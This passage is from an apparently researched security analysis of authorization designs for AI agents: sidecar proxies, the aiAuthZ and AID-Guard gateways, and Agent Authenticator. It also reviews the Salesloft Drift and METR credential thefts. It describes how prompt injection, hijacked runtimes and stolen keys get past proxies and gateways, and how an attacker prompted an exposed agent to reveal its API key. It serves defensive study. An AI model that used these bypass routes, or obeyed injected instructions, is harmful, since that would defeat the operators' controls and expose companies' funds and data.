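For production, Cao and Arango Gutierrez recommend a sidecar, a proxy that runs in its own container next to the agent's. Kubernetes groups the two containers in a pod, where they share a network. Firewall rules redirect the agent's outgoing tool calls to the proxy.

The separate container protects the policy better because Kubernetes supplies the policy from the cluster's configuration. Code in the agent's container normally can't edit it unless an operator has allowed the agent to change that configuration or has shared the policy files with both containers.

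The network route is less secure. Istio, a widely used system for managing traffic between services, also uses sidecars, and its *Security Best Practices* warns of a "minimal security boundary" between an application and its sidecar. The application may be able to remove the redirection rules or replace the proxy, and the redirection captures only TCP traffic. Istio's *Security Model* advises assuming that an attacker who compromises an application has also compromised its sidecar. Operators can make tampering harder by denying the agent's container permission to change network settings, but little still separates that container from the sidecar's.

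Istio's maintainers recommend sending outgoing traffic through a separate gateway and using Kubernetes network rules to block every other route. The gateway has to be outside the agent's pod because these rules apply to a whole pod. The Agent Identity Protocol project's plans for its sidecar include an example rule that lets the agent's pod reach GitHub. The proxy needs that route, but the agent's container gets it too. The example also directs the agent to the proxy with an environment variable, but malicious code can ignore that variable.

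CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published a stricter design. An agent's outgoing traffic goes through an NGINX proxy, and firewall rules drop everything else so that "there is no second path". This works only while the agent can't change the rules. The design also controls only where the agent can connect, so a stolen API key would still work from another network.

The table shows what malicious code could reach with the agent's privileges, assuming the localhost agent runs under the developer's account and the sidecar agent has no special rights in the cluster.

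| Target | Localhost proxy | Kubernetes sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's signing key | Can use it, and may be able to copy it | The same, because the agent still signs its own calls |
| Policy file | Can edit it | Normally out of reach |
| Direct network route to tools | Open | Redirected to the proxy, but possibly recoverable |
| Tools' own credentials | Can use any that the agent holds | The same, unless only the proxy holds them |

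The sidecar clearly improves security for the policy file and somewhat improves it for the network, but not for the agent's key or the credentials the agent holds. A tool that accepts those credentials from anyone is still exposed.

### Stolen keys and permitted payments

Cao and Arango Gutierrez clearly considered key theft. They rank ways to store the agent's private key, with dedicated hardware first, then the operating system's keychain, then an encrypted file. They prohibit keeping it in environment variables, plaintext configuration files or source code. But their list of exclusions doesn't mention stolen keys, so readers have to work out what happens if a key is stolen anyway.

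None of the proxy's five checks ties a token to a machine. A thief who can reach the proxy can sign new tokens and make any call the policy allows. The audit log would attribute these calls to the agent, and it has no field for where a call came from. A localhost proxy accepts connections only from its own machine, so a thief elsewhere can't use it directly. A proxy that serves a whole company may be easier to reach.

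Giving the tools' credentials only to the proxy prevents a bypass, but it also makes the agent's key more useful to a thief. With only that key, they can get a call past the proxy either way, but the proxy now also supplies the credential for the payment service, which they might otherwise lack.

Replacing a stolen key may not help either, because the request must be authenticated with the current private key, which the thief also has. The thief could register a new key first and lock out the real agent. The registry keeps a history of keys, so the company could discover the change, but it would then have to revoke the agent's whole identity.

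Revocation can take up to 60 seconds to reach the proxy, although a proxy that subscribes to the registry's notices can react sooner. This is an accepted risk in the sense used earlier, because Cao and Arango Gutierrez state the delay and offer a way to reduce it. The size of the loss is less clear. If nothing else enforced the daily limit, a thief making one $4,800 payment per second could take $288,000 in a minute. The company might also not revoke the agent until weeks after the theft, and the minute starts only then.

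The Agent Identity Protocol project's documentation does list stolen credentials as a threat. It describes tokens tied to a particular process and host, which the draft doesn't include. Tying tokens this way would require evidence from something other than the agent's key, because a thief with the key could sign a false host name.

The exclusions also omit harmful use of an allowed tool. Cao and Arango Gutierrez define prompt injection as content that causes an agent to attempt calls "outside its intended scope", and the allowlist is a good defense against such calls. The forged $4,800 invoice leads to a call inside that scope, so the proxy forwards it.

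The project's FAQ comes closer to stating this. It says that Agent Identity Protocol can't prevent prompt injection and only reduces its consequences, but also that a hijacked agent can't carry out dangerous operations. An agent whose job is to pay people, however, is permitted to make payments, and those are dangerous if it is hijacked. The log wouldn't show that a payment was a mistake, since it records the tool's name and a hash of the arguments but not why the agent made the payment.

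### Rewriting the exclusion

The first exclusion correctly names the attack, but an operator also needs to know which guarantee it breaks and how to restore that guarantee.

A call that avoids the proxy leaves no record in the proxy's log. Cao and Arango Gutierrez recommend that each record include a hash of the previous one. This helps reveal later changes to the log, but not calls that the proxy never received. On a developer's machine, an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the hashes, which hides the changes unless the company keeps a copy elsewhere.

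The tool's log may still show the direct call. Matching the two logs exactly would require the tool to record each call's arguments, because the proxy keeps only their hash.

A fuller version of the exclusion might read:

In enforce mode, the proxy limits an agent to the tools on its allowlist, but only for calls that go through the proxy. An attacker who controls the agent's runtime can use credentials held there to call a tool server directly, and the allowlist has no effect if the server accepts the call. To preserve the limit, operators must make each tool server reject every caller except the proxy, or give the tool's credentials only to the proxy. They must also prevent the runtime from using the proxy's credentials or changing the proxy's program or policy. A localhost proxy under the agent's own user account does not meet this requirement. Even when these protections are in place,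 the attacker can make any call that the policy allows. The proxy's audit log does not show direct calls, but it still shows calls that went through the proxy if the runtime cannot alter the log. Operators can find direct calls by looking for entries in the tool server's log that have no match in the proxy's log.

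## Moving the check off the agent's machine: aiAuthZ and AID-Guard

A local proxy offers little protection against malicious code running under the same account. Several designs from 2026 therefore assume that the agent's process may be hostile and put the check somewhere the agent has no credentials. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), for example, a broker between agents and tools limits a hijacked agent to a narrow permission that works only for that agent. aiAuthZ and AID-Guard make the same assumption. aiAuthZ focuses on who is making the request, and AID-Guard on what happens after approval.

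### aiAuthZ: authenticating the person behind the request

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) treats the agent's process, its prompt, the documents it reads and every tool call it makes as untrusted. Its gateway and policy database run on infrastructure the agent can't log in to, so malicious code in the runtime can't edit the policy.

With aiAuthZ, a payment by the invoice agent would work like this.

1. The finance manager writes, "Pay this morning's supplier invoices." Her software computes an HMAC, a code that only someone with her secret key can produce. It covers her user ID, the session ID, a hash of the message, a random number and the time.
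2. The gateway recomputes the code with its own copy of her key. It rejects the message if the time falls outside a 300-second window or if it has seen the random number before, which prevents an attacker from resending a recorded message. Otherwise, it ties the session to her.
3. The agent reads the invoices and proposes a payment. The runtime sends the call to the gateway with the ID of her latest verified message.
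4. The gateway checks whether her role may use the payment tool. It then applies rules about the call's arguments, such as a list of permitted recipients, and a limit on the number of calls.
5. The gateway logs its decision and allows or refuses the call.

This works well against impersonation. If a colleague who can't make payments writes "the finance manager approved this" in a shared channel, the gateway still applies the colleague's permissions.

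It does much less when the attack runs under the manager's own identity. Her code covers her message but not the tool call, and the gateway doesn't compare the two. Malware in the runtime could wait for her to send any message, even an unrelated one, and then use that message's ID to request any payment she is allowed to make. The ID eventually expires, but her next message supplies a new one.

The rules that Kodathala lists for arguments cover file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of written files. They don't cover amounts of money, so the company would have to add its $5,000 and $20,000 limits itself.

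### Testing the gateway

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make live agents misbehave. Each model ran each scenario five times, and he counted the attack as attempted if the model made the dangerous call in at least one run. One model completed only four scenarios because of a provider's rate limit, which left 116 pairs of model and scenario. The models attempted the attack in 44 of those pairs, and the gateway blocked every attempt. Fable 5 never attempted an attack, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each did so in five of the eight scenarios.

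That result was almost guaranteed, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners and Kodathala ran every attack as a non-owner. He acknowledges this and argues that the benefit is getting the same outcome whichever model the company uses.

His comparison on nine case studies is more informative. The full policy blocked the attack in all nine, but a version that didn't authenticate the user blocked only four. In the other five, the attacker impersonated an owner and used a tool that owners legitimately need. Without user authentication, a policy has to allow such a tool for everybody or nobody. Kodathala wrote the reduced version himself, so the comparison shows what user authentication adds to his own design, not how that design would compare with a competing product.

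The test closest to the forged invoice used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, using a list of known payees. User authentication didn't help, because the hidden instructions ran under the user's own identity. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Without any defense, no attack succeeded against either model, so the gateway would have left the company with fewer completed tasks and no measured gain in safety.

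A decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, excluding the network trip to the gateway, which is the main delay that moving the check to another machine would add. That trip probably wouldn't matter much for most agents, since the model calls in these tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

Kodathala also ran the gateway on a separate virtual machine with a real agent runtime, and the gateway refused a non-owner's shell command. But none of these experiments put malicious code in the runtime, so the case that aiAuthZ can withstand a hostile process depends more on its architecture than on the tests.

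### What aiAuthZ excludes and assumes

Kodathala says that the gateway doesn't detect injected text or prevent the model from being deceived. It also doesn't stop owners from taking destructive actions they are permitted to take, and a series of permitted calls can still be harmful in combination. He assumes that users' keys stay secret and that the gateway's host and master encryption key are trustworthy. He writes that a fully compromised gateway host "defeats the design".

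The exclusion about owners is too narrow. It describes an owner who gives a bad order, but the gateway can't distinguish that order from one invented by a compromised runtime after the owner's latest message. If the owner is allowed to delete the customer database, the gateway will also let the runtime delete it while that message is active. Kodathala does say that user authentication doesn't constrain an injection that "fires under the active user's own authority", but only in the list of threats the gateway defends against, where an operator who reads only the exclusions could easily miss it.

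The exclusions also cover bypassing the gateway through the runtime's own shell, file and web tools, which the operator can prevent. When Kodathala left these tools enabled in tests with two runtimes, the model used them and never contacted the gateway. He offers a checker that reports such tools, a network with no route out except through the gateway, and a credential broker that keeps credentials on the gateway and adds them to a call only after allowing it. He considers the broker the strongest. The broker depends on an optional mode in which the gateway forwards the call itself. By default, the gateway only returns a decision, and the runtime carries out the call. That is enough when the runtime is sound and the model has been deceived, but malicious code can ignore a refusal if it has the credentials to make the payment anyway. A company that wants protection from a hostile runtime should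 therefore require forwarding.

### AID-Guard: one approval, at most one payment

A payment can go wrong even when the gateway was right to approve it. Someone might change the request after approval, or the payment service might pay but its reply might get lost. If the agent then tries again, the company could pay twice on one approval. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) addresses this by tracking each approval until its outcome is known.

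They assume an attacker who fully controls the agent and any agents it directs. The attacker may also have an ordinary user's credentials, replay old messages, send competing requests and cause crashes. For the invoice agent, their protocol would work roughly as follows.

1. The finance manager reviews an exact list of actions, such as one payment of $3,200 to a particular supplier's account, and signs it. A model can draft the list, but the draft has no authority.
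2. The agent proposes the payment. Trusted services work out for themselves who is acting and where the values came from, and check that the request matches the list. A central database records the match.
3. The gateway reserves one use of the approval and issues a permission tied to this request and to a particular holder's key.
4. An adapter, which holds the credential for the payment service, claims the permission. If two claims arrive together, the database lets only one succeed.
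5. The adapter confirms that the request hasn't changed. If the approval depends on something that can change at the provider, such as the version of a record, the provider has to enforce that condition.
6. The adapter sends the payment and records the result.

The database checks again at steps 2, 3 and 4 that the manager's approval is still active. If she revokes it before the system commits to sending the payment, the payment stops. Revoking it afterwards doesn't cancel a request that is already on its way.

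Suppose the adapter sends the $3,200 payment and the connection drops. AID-Guard keeps the approval reserved and asks the provider what happened. It allows a replacement only if the provider confirms that no payment took place and blocks the original request from going through later. The system can then either release the reservation or transfer it to one new attempt. Let r be a reservation and E(r) the set of completed payments charged to it. Tong and colleagues' claim is that

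|E(r)| ≤ 1

even when a second attempt takes over the reservation.

This requires the provider to recognize a repeated request, report its final status reliably, and cancel it so that it has no effect if it arrives late. The provider must also keep these records long enough. Resend, an email service that Tong and colleagues tested, recognizes repeated requests for 24 hours, so the guarantee lasts no longer than that. If a provider can't do these things, a payment whose outcome is unclear stays reserved until someone resolves it. For a $3,200 invoice this seems like the right choice, since a late payment is usually easier to fix than a double one.

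AID-Guard wouldn't necessarily catch a supplier who sends the same invoice twice. If the manager approves both copies, there are two reservations, and the company pays both.

### Proofs and tests of AID-Guard

Tong and colleagues claim three properties, each under stated assumptions:

- Authorization: every action comes from an active approval and matches the exact request that the system checked.
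- Uniqueness: one reserved use produces at most one action.
- Accountability: a reader of the records can detect altered or missing evidence, and nobody may treat missing evidence as proof that nothing happened.

The paper gives proof sketches rather than complete formal proofs. It also reports exhaustive searches of two small models of the protocol, one with 199 states and the other with 312. The second search found no state in which a payment had gone through and the system also had authority to treat it as not having happened. Each model covers a single approval, so the searches don't cover many agents and providers acting at once.

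In Stripe's test mode, all 210 trials of the normal path, including retries and conflicting requests, produced the expected result. Tong and colleagues then canceled 30 payments and replaced them, and Stripe rejected every late attempt to confirm an original. In another 30 trials, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time. The cancellation won every time, so these trials didn't show what happens when the confirmation wins. Ten trials with a crash after Stripe canceled the payment but before the cancellation was recorded locally also produced no duplicate payments.

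Tong and colleagues simulated a hostile agent by submitting 44 attack sequences directly, without a model that might refuse them. All 44 succeeded without protection. AID-Guard blocked all of them and allowed 44 matching legitimate requests. This is better evidence about a hostile process than Kodathala's tests, though the approved lists were built from the benchmark's correct answers. The test shows that AID-Guard can enforce a perfect list, but in practice a finance manager would have to write or check the list.

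Exact lists also interfered with ordinary work. With AID-Guard, one model completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks, compared with 41 without it, and another completed 25, compared with 42. Of the 38 additional failures, 33 happened because the model called a listed function with arguments that didn't match. In a later run, Tong and colleagues allowed a limited range of arguments and up to three uses per entry. The models completed 22 and 26 tasks, compared with 12 and 17 under exact lists in the same run. Tong and colleagues observed no unsafe actions in that run's 864 attack trials.

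Tong and colleagues also tested the design with parts removed. Without the final check before sending, a substituted request went through. Removing the single-use permission or the block on late delivery caused no duplicates, because the test provider had its own protection against them. They rightly say that this doesn't make those parts unnecessary, but it leaves the evidence for the recovery mechanism, the most original part of the design, weaker than the evidence for the final check.

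With AID-Guard, the median request took 6.8 seconds instead of 2.9, and recovering from a lost reply took about 10 seconds. The delay hardly matters for paying invoices, but it would for an agent that makes hundreds of small calls.

Unlike Kodathala's gateway, the prototype ran on the same machine as the agent, in separate processes. Tong and colleagues assume this machine is uncompromised. They cover malicious code confined to the agent's process, but not code that gains administrator rights. They leave isolating the keys and the adapter to future work.

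### What each compromise defeats

Tong and colleagues also list exclusions, including denial of service, bad policies and working out what the user really wanted. They describe what happens if an attacker takes over particular components.

| Attacker controls | What fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the agents it directs | None of the three properties | The approved list still limits every action |
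| The key that signs extra confirmations | Assurance that a person was present to confirm | The attacker can't forge the original approval |
| Only the key that signs permissions | None of the three properties | A forged permission has no matching database record, so it doesn't work |
| The keys that sign evidence about one provider's results | Safe recovery after a lost reply from that provider | The attacker can't create an approval |
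| The key that signs approvals, the gateway, the database or the adapter | "The corresponding core property" | Not specified |

This is much more useful than a single list. For example, if someone steals the evidence keys for the payment service, the company knows to stop replacing failed payments there and look for duplicates, without having to shut down every agent.

The account is vaguest about the components that matter most, but the design suggests some of what would happen if they were compromised. Someone with the key that signs approvals could approve a payment to themselves, but each forged approval should still produce at most one payment. An attacker who controls the adapter has the payment credential and can pay any number of times without approval, so both authorization and uniqueness fail. Someone who can rewrite the database could make a used approval look unused. Tong and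 colleagues add that a dishonest database could hide recent records and present an older history that still looks consistent.

Kodathala describes aiAuthZ in enough detail to work out a similar account:

- With a user's key, a thief can sign messages as that user but not as anyone else.
- The runtime's service token isn't enough by itself, because a tool call also needs the ID of a user's current verified message.
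- If the gateway loses its record of used random numbers, an attacker can resend recorded messages, but only within the 300-second window.
- A stolen copy of the database contains users' keys in encrypted form. A thief who also has the master key can impersonate everyone.
- A malicious administrator can change the policy to allow any call, without stealing a user's key.

Kodathala's exclusions include a fully compromised gateway host and a rewrite of the entire audit database, but none of the failures in this list, several of which are probably more likely.

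Both designs also work only if there is no other route to the tools. Tong and colleagues checked 39 possible routes and credentials in their test system, but their prototype can't discover one that the operator forgot to list. When they gave the provider's credential to a separate process, it made the same change without going through AID-Guard.

### The gateway becomes the target

Moving the check off the agent's machine removes the runtime from the trusted computing base for guarantees such as "the agent pays only approved suppliers", but adds the gateway and its keys, database and administrators. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes another design with an untrusted runtime and gives a fairly complete list of what must be trusted instead, including the broker's environment and signing keys, a revocation service, the cloud provider's identity service and the access controls on the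 target systems.

Administrators are easy to leave off such a list. NIST warns that anyone who can configure the policy engine may make unauthorized changes or mistakes, and says organizations should log and audit every change. An outage is also more serious when every request depends on one gateway, because all the agents stop working at once.

Moving the check to a gateway is usually worthwhile. A runtime may load many third-party packages and act on whatever its model outputs, while a gateway can be smaller and never has to follow instructions in an email. But a compromised gateway can expose every agent that relies on it, rather than just one agent or perhaps one machine.

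Attackers have already targeted LiteLLM, a widely used gateway between applications and AI model providers that can also manage agents' access to tools. In April 2026 its maintainers disclosed a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys, which an attacker could exploit without a valid key. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reported an attempt about 36 hours after the flaw appeared in GitHub's global advisory database. The attacker went straight to the three database tables with the most valuable secrets, including the credentials for model providers. Clark saw no sign that anyone later used stolen keys. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, say that LiteLLM had released a fix before publishing its advisory, and that the impact depended on each installation's network exposure, database permissions and stored data. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42208*, an attacker might have been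 able to change the database as well as read it.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a separate set of flaws, since fixed, that could give an ordinary user full control of the gateway's server. That control would expose the administrator key, the credentials for models and tools, and conversation text. The attacker could also alter a model's replies so that an agent carried out the attacker's tool calls. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database but stores the decryption key on the same server. Obsidian Security recommends treating the gateway's administrator role as equivalent to host access.

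aiAuthZ has a similar weakness, because the gateway holds the master key for its own encrypted data. If an attacker took over the company's gateway while it was using the credential broker, they could take the payment credential and ignore the policy altogether. They could also sign messages in the finance manager's name, since the gateway has a copy of her key. Kodathala acknowledges that the log therefore can't prove to a skeptical outsider that she sent a message. If she signed with a private key and the gateway held only the public one, the attacker could still make payments but couldn't forge her instructions. As with the localhost proxy, the attacker could also rewrite the entire log and recompute its hashes.

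The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, limits similar damage by dividing authority among several roles, so that the theft of the most exposed keys has little effect. The company could similarly require two administrators to sign each policy change with keys they keep offline. This would help if someone stole one administrator's login, but a compromised gateway could ignore the signatures. For that case the company needs a limit outside the gateway, such as a $20,000 daily cap on the account, which the payment service enforces and which can't be changed with the gateway's credential.

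## Stolen tokens: the 2025 Salesloft Drift thefts

A service that stores credentials for many companies is a tempting target even if it makes no authorization decisions. The sales software company Salesloft owns one such service, Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. Companies that used Drift connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support tickets, and to other services such as Google Workspace. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen tokens to take data from many of Drift's customers.

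The published accounts don't describe the chatbot's language model playing any part in the thefts. The intruder called Salesforce directly with the stolen tokens, and anyone who copied an invoice agent's token could do the same.

### From GitHub to the token store

Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Mandiant dates the first suspicious activity to March 22 and says it included searching for secrets and copying some of them. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens.

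It is less clear how the intruder got from GitHub to AWS. In September CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder entered either, or why the tokens were in AWS. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) attributes the move to deployment secrets that Salesloft stored in GitHub. Mandiant's summary is consistent with that explanation but doesn't state it.

If SpecterOps is right, the trusted computing base for each customer's Salesforce data included Salesloft's GitHub account, which few customers would have listed. SpecterOps suggests that most of them saw Drift as just an approved Salesforce app and didn't realize they had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud.

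### Ten days of valid requests

The intruder took data from Salesforce from at least August 8 to August 18, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations", so the number that lost data may be lower.

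The intruder queried accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, exported large amounts of data, and then searched the data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues think the main aim was to collect credentials. On August 9 the intruder also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

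Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that lost data in the thefts, published a timeline of the intrusion into its Salesforce account. The intruder first logged in on August 12 at 22:14 UTC. Over the next four days they listed the kinds of records in the account, counted the records and looked up the limits on automated requests. On August 17 they bulk-exported the text of support cases, which took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no suspicious use of them.

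Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were genuine, the customers had authorized Drift, and Drift's permissions covered the records. Its authorization check worked as designed. Larsen and colleagues say the thefts did not stem from a vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform. The tokens had to stay secret to ensure that only Drift could use the connection, but attackers had stolen them.

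The intruder's requests differed from Drift's. They came from other network addresses, and some carried software names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". But such requests are stopped only if a policy checks for these differences.

### Access tokens, refresh tokens and issuer keys

A report of a stolen "token" doesn't specify how long the thief can use it or who can stop them. An access token usually expires soon, but a refresh token lets the client software obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Before issuing them, the authorization server may also require the client key, a secret that identifies the client.

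| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Make any request that one grant allows | Until the token expires | Expiry, or revocation if the service checks for it |
| Refresh token, plus the client key if required | Keep obtaining access tokens under that grant | Until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it, which may take months | Revoking the refresh token or replacing the client key, and also ending any access tokens already issued |
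| Issuer key | Create tokens for any user or permission that services accept from that issuer | Until services stop trusting the key | Removing the key from every service that trusts it, then reissuing legitimate credentials |

The Drift thefts belong mainly in the second row. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft later replaced the client keys it managed centrally and said this invalidated all affected tokens.

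Neither step helped customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key. Salesloft told them to revoke those keys at the other service. An API key often has no expiry date, so a thief can use it for at least as long as a refresh token, without renewing anything.

Revoking Drift's tokens also did not disable the credentials in the exported data. An AWS key in a support ticket works until its owner replaces it. One theft could therefore leave a company with dozens of credentials to replace, some belonging to its customers.

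There is no sign that the intruder obtained an issuer key from Salesforce or Google. With one, they could have created new tokens after August 20, even for companies that had never used Drift. In October 2026, the hosting company Vercel reported a smaller example of compromised issuer keys in its *Security Bulletins*, this time at the certificate authority eMudhra. Vercel stopped trusting the affected authorities across its platform and told customers to check any software with its own list of trusted certificates, since that software could still accept forged certificates.

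### What would have changed the outcome

A few companies used Drift differently or had stricter settings, and their experience is the best evidence of which defenses would have helped. The other judgments in this section are inferences from the timeline.

The evidence is strongest for source restrictions. Okta, an identity company that used Drift, allowed connections to its Salesforce account only from approved network addresses. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), someone tried to access the account with a compromised Drift token and failed because the connection came from an unapproved address. Okta sells security products and was describing its own success, but it matched the attempts in its logs to indicators published by Google and Mandiant.

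Other customers could probably have done the same. Drift had made its address ranges available before the attack, as Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) points out, and Salesforce supports the restriction. However, CyberScoop describes the setup as manual and often laborious because it needs input from every vendor, and Okta says many services don't offer such restrictions.

The list of addresses also has to be narrow. Drift ran on AWS, and the first address the intruder used against Cloudflare also belonged to AWS, so a rule that allowed all of Amazon's addresses would have let the intruder in. Even a narrow list might have failed if the intruder had sent the requests from inside Drift's environment.

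Another defense is to have no connection that a thief could use. Sophos (2025) used Drift without linking it directly to Salesforce, which it said significantly reduced the risk to customer data. Its Secureworks business had shut down Drift and all of Drift's integrations in April, four months before the thefts.

Narrower permissions limited how much email the thieves could reach. The stolen tokens could open only the Google Workspace accounts specifically connected to Drift. Whether narrower permissions would have helped in Salesforce depends on what access Drift needed. Cloudflare used Drift's chatbot to let website visitors contact the company. If the chatbot could have done that without reading old support cases, removing its permission to read them would have protected the cases and the 104 tokens in them.

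Proof of possession might have helped, but less reliably than Okta suggests. It stops a thief who has only the token, but Drift would have needed the matching private keys to use its tokens, and the intruder was already inside Drift's AWS environment. If Salesloft had stored the keys beside the tokens, the intruder could have copied both.

Shorter-lived access tokens would probably have changed little. The intruder could have used refresh tokens to replace them, and even a ten-minute token would have lasted about three times as long as the export of Cloudflare's data.

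Replacing the longer-lived secrets more often looks somewhat better. Cloudflare now does this weekly for services connected to Salesforce. About four and a half days passed between the intruder's first login and the export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling between the two. That assumes the intruder couldn't get the new secret from Drift and wouldn't have worked faster if they had known the schedule.

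An export limit would mainly have delayed the theft. A chatbot rarely needs every support case at once, so a low limit on Drift's account could have blocked the bulk job. But the intruder had already looked up the existing limits (to avoid detection, Cloudflare thinks) and could have copied the cases in small batches over several days, unless someone noticed and stopped it. A spending limit such as the invoice agent's works better because each extra dollar adds to the loss, while a thief needs to copy a file only once.

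Faster revocation would have helped only with earlier detection. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens two days after the last reported theft and three days after Cloudflare's export. Okta recommends a shared system for sending revocations to every connected service, but someone must first know that a token is compromised. Salesloft probably had a better chance to stop the attack in the 139 days between March 22 and August 8. If it had found the intruder in GitHub and replaced the exposed secrets, the intruder might never have reached the tokens.

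Immediately after the August 20 revocation, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would have put new tokens in Drift's environment. An intruder who could still read the token store could have stolen them, and Mandiant reports suspicious activity until September 5. Salesloft doesn't report any theft of new tokens, and Salesforce disabled the integration by the end of August, but it would have been safer to secure the store before asking anyone to reconnect.

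A vendor can also shut down the compromised system and leave the stolen tokens working. Context.ai, which sold a workspace for AI agents, stopped an intrusion in March 2026 and shut down the affected AWS environment. In April it learned that the intruder had probably taken customers' OAuth tokens before the shutdown, according to its *Security Update* (2026). One token apparently gave access to Vercel's Google Workspace, because a Vercel employee had granted the product "Allow All" permissions. Shutting down Context.ai's servers couldn't cancel that token, since Google decides whether to accept it.

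Similar thefts have continued. From late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another service that connects to Salesforce. In June 2026, at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed that a breach at the business intelligence company Klue had affected them through the same kind of connection (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*).

### The METR key theft of 2026

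Some thieves want access to AI models rather than to a company's data. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that hackers were stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running models on someone else's account. METR, which evaluates AI models, had suffered such a theft in March.

METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, through a web app that was supposed to require a Google login. The researcher had built the app with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check, exposing the agents to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and prompted an agent to reveal the API key it used to call its model. The attacker also added their own login key so that they could return to the server. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000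 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

As in the Drift thefts, the attacker had a genuine credential and the provider accepted it. The key kept working for weeks. METR mentions rate limits but no restriction on where the key could be used. METR didn't notice the theft sooner because its evaluations use models heavily and often produce spurious errors, and because its dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users.

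Narrow permissions limited the harm to METR. The stolen key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to the credentials for unreleased ones. METR believes that the attacker obtained no sensitive information.

A spending limit would probably have helped METR more than an export limit would have helped Drift's customers. METR's attacker used about $29,000 in credits per day on average, so the loss grew for as long as the key worked. At the time, this kind of key didn't support spending limits. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, but its legitimate use is so heavy that any threshold would have to be fairly high.

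The rule in Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which keeps credentials away from the model, would have stopped the agent from revealing the key. The attacker might still have stolen it, because they could also log in to the server and could probably have found the key there. Keeping the key on a separate broker would have stopped the attacker from copying it from the server, but the attacker could still have run up charges through the exposed agents until METR shut the server down.

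## Keys that cannot be copied but can still be used: Agent Authenticator

Storing a key in secure hardware can stop an attacker from copying it but not from using it. The same is true of moving METR's key to a broker. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design that an independent researcher published in November, would store AI agents' keys in secure hardware.

Ganesan modeled Agent Authenticator on passkeys, which many people use to log in to websites. A passkey is a private key for one site, often held in secure hardware. The browser supplies the site's address, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that works on the real one. Passkeys don't suit agents because a person must approve each use, for example with a fingerprint.

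The design divides the runtime into an agent process and a harness. The agent process includes the model-driven program and everything it starts, and Ganesan treats all of it as untrusted. The harness launches that process and controls its network connections. Neither part holds the private keys. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps them in the machine's secure hardware and must run outside the agent's user account or sandbox.

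### Enrollment and payment

The company would enroll its invoice agent like this.

1. The harness asks the payment service to register the agent, and the service replies with a random number.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair in secure hardware, for this agent and this service only. It also produces an attestation that includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The finance manager reads a plain-language draft of a mandate, on the computer or her phone, and signs it with her own passkey. The mandate identifies the agent's key and lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, the minimum level of hardware protection and an expiry date.
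4. The payment service checks the attestation, the mandate and her signature. It then links the agent's public key to her account as a separate credential, which it can revoke without affecting her own login.

To pay a $3,200 invoice, the agent requests a signature from the authenticator. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and, if the mandate requires approval, sends the manager a summary and waits for her to sign. It then signs a statement that contains the action, the service's address, a fresh challenge from the service, a counter and a hash of the mandate. The harness takes the address from its live connection, so the model can't set it.

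The payment service repeats most of these checks. It confirms that the credential is active, that the address is its own, that the challenge is fresh and that the signature is valid. If the counter hasn't increased, the service revokes the credential because somebody may have cloned the key. It also compares the action with the mandate, checks the level of hardware protection and looks for the manager's approval if the action needs it. Finally, it issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key through DPoP.

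There may be a gap after that last step. A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of a request, so the service would have to limit the token to the approved payment, but Ganesan's list of checks doesn't include such a limit. Without it, an agent could get a token for a $3,200 payment and use it to pay $4,800.

### What the attestation establishes

Hardware manufacturers use different attestation formats. Ganesan converts them into four levels so that a service can set a simple rule, such as requiring AL2 for payments:

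- AL0: ordinary software holds the key.
- AL1: the operating system's key store holds the key without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity.
- AL2: dedicated secure hardware holds the key, but nothing isolates the rest of the machine's software.
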